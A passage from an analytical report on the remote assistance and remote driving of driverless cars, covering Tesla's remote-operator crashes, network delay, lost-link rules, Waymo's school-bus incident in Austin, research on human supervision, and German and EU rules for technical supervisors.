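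Tesla justifies remote driving by saying that staff can quickly move a car out of a "compromising position" without waiting for emergency workers or a field team. This is reasonable when the car is stopped in a fast lane. In the formula from the section on safe stops, remote driving shortens *T*, the time until someone clears the stop, but adds the risk of another maneuver. That risk is much harder to justify on a quiet street, where a stopped car is almost harmless.

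Tesla has reported five crashes in which a remote operator was driving. *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (Electrek, 2026) describes the first three, and *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) describes the other two.

| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | A metal fence, after mounting a curb | 8 mph |
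| January 2026 | Austin | A temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | A hidden tree stump beside a dead-end road | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | A parked SUV, on a street also narrowed by a concrete mixer truck | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | A dumpster in an alley | 1 mph |

The last three caused only property damage. They happened on a dead-end road, a residential street and an alley, where a stopped car is unlikely to be hit hard. Waiting for a field team would probably have caused little more than a delay, although the Dallas car may have been blocking the street.

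Lambert points out that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but companies file these reports only after crashes. Calculating a crash rate for remote takeovers would require the total number of takeovers, which Tesla has not disclosed.

Five of Tesla's 36 robotaxi incident reports, or about 14 percent, involve a remote driver. If Tesla uses remote driving as rarely as it claims, remote drivers cover far less than 14 percent of the distance, so remote driving is probably much more crash-prone per mile than the ADS. The comparison is unfair to the operators, since they take over only in awkward places where the software could not continue, but it does suggest that they are not a dependable backup.

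### Staff in and around Tesla's cars

Tesla also relies on people who are physically present. As of October 2026, all its robotaxis in California had a safety driver behind the wheel, according to Understanding Robots. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Tesla (2026) said its cars in the state had completed every ride during the San Francisco blackout. Because those cars had human drivers, this is not evidence of how its driverless cars would have coped.

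Tesla's robotaxi service in Texas started in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars, and Tesla began running some cars without them in January 2026. Futurism relays a report from that month that Tesla staff were following those robotaxis in another car. By October, Tesla had registered 158 Cybercabs in the state. Cybercabs have no steering wheel or pedals, so remote control may matter more for them, because a firefighter or field worker can't get in and drive one away. A fired Tesla manager sued the company in July, alleging that it overextended the safety operators overseeing its robotaxis (Campbell, 2026, *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*).

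### Late advice and late steering

Waymo's remote agents advise the car rather than drive it, so if an answer arrives late, the car keeps braking, steering and monitoring for cyclists, and the worst direct result is usually a longer stop. A car driven remotely keeps following the last command it received until the next one arrives.

During a quarter-second delay, a car travels about 1.1 meters at 10 miles per hour and about 7 meters at 65 miles per hour.

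Video takes time to reach a remote driver, and the driver's command takes time to travel back. If each takes a quarter of a second, the link adds half a second to the driver's reaction time. The table uses a reaction time of 1.1 seconds, the faster end of the range that Exponent gave for human drivers in its analysis of the Cruise crash.

| Speed | One-way delay only (0.25 s) | Driver in the car (1.1 s) | Remote driver (1.6 s) |
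|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.2 m | 1.0 m | 1.4 m |
| 10 mph | 1.1 m | 4.9 m | 7.2 m |
| 65 mph | 7.3 m | 32.0 m | 46.5 m |

At 65 miles per hour, the link's delay adds about 14.5 meters, or roughly three car lengths, to the stopping distance. At 10 miles per hour it adds about 2.2 meters, which may not matter on an open road but is more than enough to hit a dumpster in a narrow alley. Tesla's speed limit therefore makes remote crashes less severe but does not prevent them.

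Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but knows of no equivalent figure for remote assistance. Nuro reported a one-way delay of 200 milliseconds. Motional reported 300 milliseconds from the vehicle to its staff and 80 in the other direction. May Mobility reported an average of 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500. Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that allows its staff to drive vehicles remotely, gave no figure.

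The same numbers weaken the senator's case against Waymo's overseas agents. Working from the Philippines adds about a tenth of a second in each direction, which hardly matters when an exchange takes several seconds, though it would matter much more if the agents were steering. Tesla made a case similar to the senator's to the California commission, arguing that operators in the United States have better network connections and are more reliable for "safety-critical interventions".

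Tesla's phrase also fits poorly with its letter to Markey, which presents remote driving as a way to recover a stuck car. If an intervention is critical to safety, a slow or broken remote connection is also a safety hazard.

### If the link fails during remote driving

Companies currently decide where to allow remote driving mainly by measuring network performance. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, written by four engineers, including one from the remote-driving company Vay, argues that this is a weak basis for safety because it is almost impossible to guarantee a sufficiently reliable connection.

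One of its examples is a driverless car that reaches a construction site outside its operational design domain (ODD). The car calls a remote operator, who guides it through, and then the ADS resumes driving. If the link fails halfway, the operator can no longer control the car, and the ADS is in a place it was not designed to drive. The car's behavior is then undefined, so it might hit a construction worker, or brake as hard as it can and be struck from behind.

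SAE's J3016 standard doesn't settle what a remotely driven car should do if it loses its connection outside its operational design domain (ODD). Leaving the ODD normally triggers a fallback, but this car has already left it. The standard leaves the lost connection to failure mitigation, which may only mean stopping in the lane. In an earlier study, some of the same engineers simulated a remotely driven car braking in a straight line on a city street with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and judged this way of stopping unsafe under their assumptions.

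They therefore propose instead that a company allow remote operation only where the vehicle can still perform an adequate minimal risk maneuver by itself if the link fails. A dedicated system separate from the ADS could perform this maneuver, and the safety argument would then depend on that system instead of the radio link.

This would be expensive for some companies. A company may want remote driving because its ADS can't handle construction sites, but the rule would require it to build a system that can at least find a safe place to stop in one. That should be easier than driving through the site, but the vehicle would still need to sense the workers and barriers around it. The rule also doesn't specify how safe a stop has to be to count as adequate.

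Low speed makes the rule much easier to meet. With firm braking at 5 meters per second squared, a car traveling at 10 miles per hour stops within about 2 meters in less than a second. At 65 miles per hour, it needs about 84 meters and almost six seconds, during which the lane may curve or traffic may close in from behind. A straight stop at Tesla's limit is therefore probably acceptable in most places, but not on a railroad crossing. Markey asked each company how it plans to handle a failed connection. Tesla's letter mentions a connection check before the operator takes over but does not explain what the car does if the link drops afterward.

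Remote assistance passes this test more easily, as long as the car stays within its operational design domain (ODD). Waymo wrote that its cars can keep driving safely after losing the connection until they find a place to pull over. Motional's cars also stop when this happens, and Aurora requires that a truck's safety not depend on getting an answer from remote staff.

### What the companies would not disclose

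None of the seven companies told Markey how often its staff help its vehicles. Waymo argued that the figures would show competitors its engineering progress and growth plans. Tesla cited "highly sensitive trade secrets", and May Mobility added that the industry has no standard measure, so the numbers could mislead.

Missy Cummings gave another motive in remarks relayed by Futurism, saying companies hide the numbers because the public would otherwise realize how limited the vehicles are.

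Waymo provided 400,000 rides a week in February. Seventy agents working around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, or about 106 seconds per ride, which is too little time for them to steer the cars through whole trips. But if each answer takes 30 seconds, they could still give up to three or four answers per ride, or about one every three miles. The true figure must be lower, because agents are not always busy and spend some of their time on crashes. Waymo's published figures are compatible both with cars that rarely need help and with cars that need it on most trips.

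Waymo reasonably argues that the raw number of requests is a poor measure because its cars resolve most of them alone. But Markey also asked what share of remote sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan, which would avoid that problem, and Waymo withheld that figure as well. Its trade-secret argument may have some merit, but Waymo made the same argument about its blackout stoppages before publishing the count. Motional gave a partial answer. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 percent. The drop reflects which problem its engineers have reduced, but not how often the cars need help.

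Markey also asked about every crash or near-miss in which remote staff had played a part. Motional replied that it had none. Tesla did not answer the question in its letter of 26 March, though its remote operators had already driven into the fence and the barricade by then. Tesla had reported its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) but kept the descriptions confidential, so the public did not learn what had happened until Tesla released them in May. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote operations.

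### Independent audits

TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, audited Waymo's remote assistance program. Waymo (2025) announced the result in November 2025, describing itself as the first driverless-vehicle company to complete such an audit. The auditors reviewed training and working practices and observed a remote assistance site for several days. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, they also examined cybersecurity and checked that the agents' work counted as remote assistance, not remote driving.

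The audit compared Waymo's program with the industry's own guidance, a 2023 best practice on remote assistance from the consortium AVSC. Aurora, an AVSC member, wrote that it had led the consortium's effort to define remote assistance. No federal standard for remote assistance exists.

Waymo's descriptions of the audit don't mention any test of how often agents answer correctly or how long cars wait when hundreds send requests at once. The San Francisco blackout tested those wait times about a month after the announcement. A program can follow the guidance on training and procedures and still have too few staff to handle a surge in requests.

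An earlier TÜV SÜD review covered Waymo's work with police, fire and ambulance services and used a different AVSC guideline. Waymo (2024) reported that it had trained more than 15,000 emergency workers from over 75 agencies. A year later, its hotline failed San Francisco's dispatchers during the blackout.

Tesla's letter describes only internal checks. Tesla reviews selected sessions every week, and senior staff decide whether the operator took the right action. An operator who lacks some necessary knowledge leaves active duty for coaching. An outside auditor using the AVSC guidance could assess Tesla's advice to its cars but not the five crashes in the table, because the guidance excludes remote driving.

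## How well people can supervise vehicles from a distance

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a question to a remote agent, received a wrong answer and drove past the bus. These details come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Senator Markey's office used the case to criticize Waymo's remote staff.

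### The school bus in Austin

Just before eight o'clock on a clear morning, the bus was stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, which has two through lanes in each direction and no divider. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the driver's side, were out. The Waymo car, coming the other way, stopped as Texas law requires and was the first vehicle to do so.

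While the Waymo car was stopped, three cars passed the bus in the next westbound lane. It sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by in the lane to the Waymo car's right. Then an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

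The NTSB did not determine the probable cause or explain the agent's answer. One guess is that the question contributed to the problem, because it covers both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, and a bare "No" doesn't show which part the agent was answering. Another guess is that the agent saw other cars drive by and concluded that the signals were off.

In this case the car had already done the right thing by stopping, and the remote agent's answer undid it, although people usually expect remote staff to catch the car's mistakes. Waymo's software gave a one-word answer from the agent in Michigan more weight than whatever the car's cameras showed of the lights and stop arms, even though the agent was presumably looking through the same cameras.

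Waymo had good reason to involve a person, because its software had a record of passing school buses. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least two dozen violations in Austin by January 2026, at least four of them after Waymo's November software update meant to fix the problem. Without the agent, the car might have stayed where it was or driven past on its own, as others had.

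In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began to examine whether the update had stopped Waymo robotaxis from running school bus stop signs, as Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents the agency had counted came after the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

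Waymo told CBS News that none of the Austin incidents had led to a collision and that its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do. It said human drivers in the district had committed more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street were ordinary passenger cars, which supports the claim somewhat. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison would need to count how many stopped buses each group encountered.

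### Joining a scene cold

An agent who answers requests from a queue hasn't seen what happened before the request arrived. Researchers have mostly measured the time needed to catch up in people sitting in the driver's seat. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a study of vibrating alerts in automated cars, cites earlier findings that a person needs 7 to 12 seconds to understand the scene after a request to take over, and up to 20 seconds to judge how fast the surrounding vehicles are moving.

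People supervising from a distance seem to be no quicker. Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) reports that participants watching several driverless cars in a simulated control room took an average of 13 seconds to respond to a possible problem. At 35 miles per hour, the speed limit on East Oltorf Street, a car covers about 200 meters in that time. Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers’ reaction time* (2024) reports that a reading task slowed remote drivers' reactions by an average of 5.3 seconds, enough for a car to travel another 83 meters at the same speed.

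A person supervising remotely has almost no chance of preventing a crash that develops within a few seconds. The Cruise car in San Francisco came to its final stop less than nine seconds after it hit the pedestrian.

The delay matters much less once a car has stopped in a safe place. If an agent takes 15 seconds to answer a question about a school bus, the passenger waits 15 seconds. However, Waymo's agents answer within seconds on average, so some may be replying before they fully understand the scene. Answering a yes-or-no question about one object takes less understanding than driving does, so agents don't necessarily need 7 to 12 seconds. Still, a company with a long queue of questions has a reason to reward fast answers, and a blackout would increase the pressure to answer quickly.

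### Seeing the road through a video link

Remote staff also see less than a driver does. Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness*, had 37 drivers act as remote assistants for a simulated shuttle at a busy city intersection. The shuttle could not get the traffic signal's data and had stopped before a left turn. Each participant watched the oncoming cars, cyclists and pedestrians and pressed a button when the gap was large enough. They did this 24 times, in clear weather and in fog, with three camera angles. In half the trials, the screen showed boxes around other road users, drawn from the shuttle's sensor data.

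Fog cut visibility to 25 meters, which a car at the simulated speed of 40 kilometers per hour covers in about 2.3 seconds. The fog led to more collisions, lower awareness of the situation and a higher mental workload. The boxes brought safety and awareness in fog back to about the level of clear weather, although participants took longer to decide with them. The camera angle made little difference.

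The shuttle evidently followed bad clearances, since participants caused collisions. The study therefore measured the assistants' mistakes, many of which a real automated driving system (ADS) should catch. The boxes come from the vehicle's own sensors, so they can compensate for fog on the video but not for a person the software misses. The experiment did not test this limit. Cruise's software detected the trapped woman's legs only briefly, so an assistant who relied on boxes would probably have seen none around her.

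*Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) tested how delay affects remote driving. Twenty-five people remotely steered a simulated car past a rolling obstacle, a construction site, pedestrians getting off a bus and a faulty railroad crossing. Even under the best conditions, the equipment took 413 milliseconds to show the result of a steering movement. The researchers added 100 or 300 milliseconds to this delay and compared two levels of video quality.

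Participants crashed about 2.3 times as often with the longer added delay, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 7.55. The data are compatible with anything from 31 percent fewer crashes to more than seven times as many. Average speed changed little, and participants made more steering corrections when the delay was longer. Because the study had only 25 participants and few crashes, the lack of a statistically significant effect on crashes is weak evidence that the delay is safe.

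Trautmannsheimer and colleagues put more weight on heart measurements, which they consider an early sign of overload. Those results are hard to trust because their table shows both a faster heart rate and longer gaps between heartbeats, when a faster heart rate means shorter gaps.

They also describe a 2019 experiment by Neumeier and colleagues, in which 150 milliseconds of delay did not significantly impair remote driving. People often coped with 300 milliseconds at low speed or in simple scenes, but it clearly impaired their driving in complex ones. If that is right, every condition in the 2026 experiment had enough delay to cause trouble, which may be why the differences between them were small. In a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, heavy video compression made remote operators react significantly more slowly, while moderate compression bothered them without measurably slowing them.

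### Attention and the ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person. That person has to handle the hardest cases, gets little practice because the machine does the routine work, and must stay alert while almost nothing happens. She cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour.

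An older simulator experiment, *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, fits her account. Participants watched the road for hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated automated car. As the drive went on, they detected far fewer hazards and reacted more slowly. They also found the task demanding and stressful, so the decline was probably not just laziness.

Researchers dispute how far such laboratory results apply to real jobs. Skeptics point out that people who monitor equipment for a living take breaks, and that laboratory displays may be unusually boring (Wohleber, 2019, *Vigilance and Automation*). Others reply that automation turns operators into monitors however good the display is, so the problem will get worse. Settling this for driverless cars would require measurements over whole shifts in working control rooms.

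Waymo and Tesla largely avoid long, uneventful monitoring because their remote staff answer requests from a queue. But each agent starts without having watched the situation develop, and nobody may notice a car that is in trouble but hasn't requested help. A company that wants to catch such cars has to pay people to watch, and their attention will probably fade. According to NC State (2026), the psychologist Jing Feng and other researchers have proposed a redesign of remote operation meant to keep people alert when they look after several vehicles.

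Bainbridge's point about lack of practice applies only partly to remote staff. An agent who serves a whole fleet sees many more awkward situations than the owner of one automated car would, and Kröger and Brettin expect agents to make fewer errors as they gain experience. But better software removes the easy requests first, leaving agents with fewer and harder ones. Kröger and Brettin call it paradoxical to hand the hardest situations back to a human when automation was meant to remove human error. They expect more mistakes when a person suddenly has to work hard after a long period with little to do.

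### How many vehicles one person can watch

Over two decades, researchers have estimated that one person can supervise anywhere from two to 12 automated vehicles or robots. Much of the disagreement comes from mixing two jobs, watching vehicles and helping them. Bogg and Birrell (2025), in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, therefore tested only watching. Their 24 participants monitored three, five, seven and nine simulated cars driving around Coventry in 15-minute sessions. If a car seemed to need help, the participant handed it to another operator.

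Each car produced a situation that might require intervention about once every ten minutes. The middle column of the table is based on that rate.

| Cars watched | Average time between situations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 minutes 20 seconds | Needless interventions |
| 5 | 2 minutes | Highest awareness of the situation |
| 7 | 1 minute 26 seconds | Upper end of the best range for monitoring |
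| 9 | 1 minute 7 seconds | Manageable for a short surge |

Coventry University's press release contradicts the paper on the last row. The release reports that performance dropped considerably at nine cars, but the paper's abstract, which is the better source, reports no significant decline during temporary surges. Both describe five cars as a good number.

The number of cars one person can supervise depends on how often the cars need attention. If each car needed help once a day, a person watching five would handle five events a day and spend the rest of the shift in the conditions Bainbridge warned about. Adding more cars would make the job less boring but also raise the risk of several problems at once, as in Wuhan and San Francisco.

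How well people supervise vehicles remotely also depends on the interface. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) gave 23 people up to four simultaneous requests for help and compared three ways of guiding a car. Participants clearly preferred an interface for planning the car's path, and resolved the fewest requests when they had to guide its trajectory.

Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026) report in *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* that some companies plan to go much further, with one person supervising more than 30 vehicles. They argue that supervising remotely is fundamentally different from being a safety driver in the car, and that some remote roles should perhaps be limited or avoided. Waymo had roughly one agent for every 43 cars in February, but its agents don't watch the cars, so the Coventry experiment doesn't show that it has too few.

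### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. A person may miss a problem because no alarm went off, or follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), a second paper on the Coventry experiment, found that messages from the cars influenced participants more than anything else did. When a car requested help, participants intervened 92 percent of the time. When it didn't, they held back 94 percent of the time. This works well if the cars are right about when they need help. The 94 percent figure covers both harmless stops and cars that were stuck but didn't request help, so it doesn't show how many stuck cars participants would have missed.

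The experiment also produced evidence against simple overtrust. Normally, the border around a car's video turned amber after the car had stood still for ten seconds. When the researchers left this alert out, participants intervened more often, whether or not the car needed help, although the researchers had expected them to overlook cars that did. Participants were also more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still (a correlation of 0.83). More than half of the needless interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out.

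Bogg and Birrell suggest that cars should send reassuring messages when all is well and no message when the software is uncertain. That should reduce needless interventions, but it depends on the software detecting its own uncertainty. The Cruise software had misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact, so under this rule the car might well have sent a reassuring message while it was dragging someone.

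In the school bus case, the car had stopped correctly and the agent overruled it, so the case is not a textbook example of automation bias. The design relied too heavily on the agent, whose answer was enough to end a stop.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist M. C. Elish, describes cases in which blame for a failure falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control over the system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

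Within days of the NTSB's preliminary report, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet published *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), but the NTSB had made no such finding. An agent gave a wrong answer, but Waymo wrote the question, chose to accept a single reply, and decided to let the car proceed without a further check.

Elish's idea only partly fits this case, because the agent made the key decision. The bus's lights were flashing in clear daylight, and nothing in the public record suggests that the scene was hard to interpret. How much blame is fair depends on whether the agent had a clear picture and enough time, and the NTSB has not published either detail.

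Koopman (2026) worries that companies can also shift blame in the other direction, by maintaining that remote assistants have no safety role and that the AI is responsible. He calls this "accountability laundering". A machine cannot be held to account, so there might be nobody to blame after a remote assistant gives a harmful answer. He compares this to a surgeon who gives a dangerous command to a partly automated robot and then says that the robot's software was in charge.

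### Testing for meaningful human control

In 2018, partly in response to the debate on autonomous weapons, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a way to judge such cases. They argued that people have meaningful control over a system if it meets two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system's behavior to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designed or operates the system to understand what it can do and accept responsibility for its effects.

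In Austin, the main reason to stay stopped was that a child might cross the road. The Waymo car first stopped for that reason, so the system met the tracking condition until the agent's answer arrived. The car then drove off while the stop arms that should have kept it stopped were still extended, so the system no longer met the condition. A simpler test, whether a human made the decision, would have classed this as human control. The tracking condition is more useful because it applies to the car, the agent and the software between them as one system.

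The tracing condition is harder to judge. It requires understanding as well as involvement, so the agent would have needed to know that a "No" would send the car past the bus and that nothing else would stop it. The engineers and managers who chose that arrangement probably understood it much better. The responsible people therefore probably exist, most of them at Waymo, but the public cannot identify them. German and European rules make tracing easier by giving the remote supervisor specific duties.

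### The reply that remote staff only resolve stops

Companies can reply that remote staff should not be judged on how well they prevent crashes, because the ADS does that and the staff are there to get stopped cars moving again.

It would be dangerous for a company to rely on a remote worker who needs 13 seconds to respond as the last safeguard for a moving car. Remote staff are useful after a crash. When a Waymo car hit a student on foot in Santa Monica, California, an agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB. The student reported minor injuries. Nobody at Cruise seems to have made a similar 911 call in 2023.

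The reply is weakest when a stopped car starts moving again, because ending a stop that protects someone is a safety decision. The agent in Austin never had to react to an emergency, since the car was stationary and could have waited, but the agent still decided whether the car would drive past a bus with children boarding. For this reason, Koopman argues that every remote role, including advising a car, carries some responsibility for safety.

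Training is one way to reduce wrong answers. In August 2026, the industry consortium AVSC published guidance on training, qualifying and assessing remote assistants, *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (SAE International, 2026). But even a well-trained assistant will sometimes be wrong, so the design also has to limit the effect of a single mistake.

Suppose 1,000 cars a week send the school bus question while stopped in front of a bus with active signals, and agents wrongly answer "No" once in 1,000 cases. One car a week then passes a loading bus. If a second agent must agree, and the two make mistakes independently, this happens about once in 19 years. But if one mistake in ten has a cause that affects both agents, such as a poor camera view, it happens about once every ten weeks.

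A stricter rule would keep the car stopped for as long as its cameras detect flashing lights or an extended stop arm, even if the agent tells it to go. If the software is wrong about the bus, the passenger and the traffic behind are delayed. Applying such a rule to every kind of question would strand many cars, because agents are often there to correct what the software has misread. The rule makes most sense where going by mistake could kill someone and staying by mistake would only cause a delay.

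## The human supervisor required by German and European law

Under German law, a driverless car must check any maneuver its remote supervisor orders and refuse it if it would endanger people. The Waymo car in Austin, by contrast, treated one "No" from a remote agent as permission to pass a school bus. Germany introduced its rule in 2021, when it added sections 1d to 1l to its Road Traffic Act and opened approved areas of public road to Level 4 vehicles. The government explained in its bill that the law would fill the gap until EU rules were ready.

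The practical details are in an implementing ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), last amended in May 2026. The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) approves the vehicle, and a state authority separately approves the area where it will drive. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, applies for approval of the area and appoints the supervisor.

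### A safe stop in German law

*Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a report by the German parliament's research service, quotes the legal definition of the minimal risk condition (MRC). The vehicle must have stopped in the safest possible place and switched on its hazard lights, so that its occupants and everyone around it are as safe as the traffic situation allows. SAE's definition in J3016 requires neither the safe place nor the lights.

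"As safe as possible" still has the ambiguity that Smith found in J3016, because it could mean the safest place this car can reach or the safest place a better-designed car could reach. The German approval procedure partly makes up for this, because the KBA examines the manufacturer's safety concept in advance and can reject a design that would often stop in traffic.

The Act requires a vehicle to bring itself to an MRC when:

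- it could continue only by breaking traffic law;
- it reaches a limit of its system or the edge of its approved area;
- a technical fault impairs its driving;
- the supervisor or a passenger switches the driving function off;
- the supervisor orders a maneuver that would endanger people;
- its radio link breaks, or someone gains unauthorized access to it.

When a vehicle must stop because of a defect, the ordinance allows it to drive only at walking pace with its hazard lights on after it has braked from normal speed. At 6 kilometers per hour, it takes a minute to cover 100 meters. This limit is sensible for a shuttle in a town center, but a car that crosses a motorway to the shoulder at walking pace exposes its passengers to fast traffic for much longer than one that coasts there at 60 kilometers per hour.

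### The technical supervisor

The Act defines the technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*) as a natural person who can switch off the driving function during a trip and approve maneuvers. A company can't fill the role itself, and neither can software. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle all the time, because the Act requires the vehicle to drive without constant supervision.

If a double-parked van blocks the lane and the only way past crosses a solid line, the car first enters an MRC. It can then send the supervisor possible maneuvers, with enough data to judge them, and the supervisor approves one or specifies another. The car checks that maneuver against what its sensors detect and carries it out only if nobody would be in danger, so the supervisor cannot force a maneuver.

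The check would help guard against a mistake like the one in Austin, but as with Waymo's cars, it is weakest when the car has asked for help because it can't interpret the scene.

The ordinance also sets qualifications. A supervisor needs:

- a degree or a state-certified technician's diploma in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering;
- training by the vehicle's manufacturer;
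- a driver's license for that class of vehicle;
- a certificate of good conduct and no more than three penalty points.

The supervisor can delegate work to people with at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. These assistants must train with the manufacturer at least once a year and pass a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns.

Waymo requires much less formal education of its agents. An engineering degree probably helps someone judge whether a car with a power fault can still drive, but it is much less relevant to judging whether a bus has its stop arms out. The simulated breakdowns test the necessary skills more directly. The research service cites a 2024 study by the Fraunhofer IAO institute, which found that companies consider the qualifications required of supervisors too high. The supplier Continental wants simpler monitoring duties.

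The sections of the ordinance on keepers and supervisors set no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor, but they create a lot of work per stop. Before ending an MRC, the supervisor must investigate what caused it and whether it was necessary, and record the result. Because a car blocked by a van is already in an MRC, this duty seems to cover even a request that a Waymo agent would answer in seconds. A fleet that sent requests for help as often as Waymo's did during the San Francisco blackout would need many more people to handle them.

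Driverless vehicles in Germany also have to record when and how often a supervisor approves an alternative maneuver. The KBA and the state authority can obtain these records to check compliance. American companies refused to give Senator Markey similar figures, so German regulators will have much better evidence about remote operations, although the public may not.

### The lost-link rule

The radio link matters for safety because the supervisor needs it to switch the car off, and the car needs it to report a fault. Kröger and Brettin found that a vehicle may drive on when it should stop, which is another reason to require a stop when the link breaks. Stopping is also a reasonable precaution if an intruder has taken over the connection.

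However, a car doesn't drive any worse when it loses its phone signal. When the network fails across a city, the rule stops every car that depends on that network at about the same time, as may have happened in Wuhan.

The number of stops depends heavily on how long an interruption must last to count as a broken link, but the Act does not specify a duration. Kröger and Brettin's causes of stops include both long interruptions and short ones, such as dead spots, that last longer than permitted. Suppose 100 cars each drive 10 hours a day, and each loses its link for a few seconds once every 10 driving hours and for more than a minute once every 1,000. Stopping at every interruption would produce about 100 stops a day. Waiting a minute before stopping would reduce this to about one, but a car would sometimes drive for up to a minute with nobody able to switch it off.

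Waiting a minute hardly helps in a citywide outage, because all 100 cars still stop a minute later. Getting them moving again is also slow. Under the ordinance, a vehicle without conventional controls can leave an MRC only when the supervisor initiates it, and the supervisor can't do that remotely until the link returns. If five supervisors then split the stops, and each stop takes one of them five minutes to investigate and record, the last car leaves 100 minutes after the network recovers.

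When applying for an operating area, the keeper must prove that the supervisor can switch the vehicle off and approve maneuvers there at all times. The authority must withdraw the approval if this is no longer guaranteed. These rules should exclude places with poor reception. But the authority disregards unforeseeable circumstances, such as force majeure, when judging whether an area is suitable. A blackout that takes down the mobile network might fall under that exception, although it is hard to call this unforeseeable after the events in Wuhan and San Francisco.

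The rule would do much less harm if the cars stopped somewhere harmless. The legal definition calls for a place that is as safe as possible, and the clause on lost links sets no deadline for reaching it. A network outage is not a defect in the vehicle, so the walking-pace limit does not seem to apply, and a working car could arguably drive on at normal speed to the next parking space. A manufacturer that programmed its cars to brake in their lanes would struggle to show that the lane was the safest possible place. Even so, a large fleet might run out of good places to stop.

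The KBA can test part of this. It selects scenarios from the manufacturer's catalog for road tests, supplemented by track tests and simulations, and testers may deliberately cause faults. The ordinance requires at least a simulation of every relevant requirement. But, as under the Chinese standard, a fleet-wide outage is hard to test. It would come up only if the manufacturer's hazard analysis included it or the KBA raised it.

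### The European remote intervention operator

EU law lets a manufacturer leave out the remote supervisor if it can show that its vehicle is safe without one. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers type approval, the approval of a vehicle type before sale, for fully automated vehicles. It gives a remote intervention operator a role only "where applicable to the ADS safety concept".

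Where the role exists, the operator may activate or switch off the automated driving system (ADS), request a minimal risk maneuver, confirm a maneuver that the ADS proposes while the vehicle is stopped, and change the route, but must not drive. Tesla's remote driving would therefore fall outside this role. Germany allows remote driving under a separate 2025 ordinance.

The vehicle must have cameras that show the operator its interior and surroundings, and an audiovisual link through which passengers can call. The operator must also be able to open powered doors. These requirements would have helped in Wuhan only if the link had been working.

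The EU rules for the stop are close to the German ones. The vehicle has to stop in the safest possible place, considering the traffic and the road, and should aim to brake no harder than 4 meters per second squared unless it has a severe failure. At that rate, a vehicle traveling at 100 kilometers per hour stops in about seven seconds and 96 meters, which gives following drivers some time to react. The EU rules list loss of connectivity among the critical scenarios that the ADS has to handle, but their points on system limits, failures and safe stops contain no separate rule for it. The manufacturer can therefore choose a response but has to justify it to the approval authority.

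The EU text is weaker on what happens after a collision. The ADS must aim to stop and then aim to perform a minimal risk maneuver. It may resume normal operation only after its self-checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the vehicle is in a safe operational state. The Cruise car's pullover was its version of such a maneuver, and because no part of the car had failed, a self-check would probably have found nothing wrong. A minimal risk maneuver must aim to minimize risk, which would count against the pullover, but the text doesn't require the car to stay still until someone has looked underneath.

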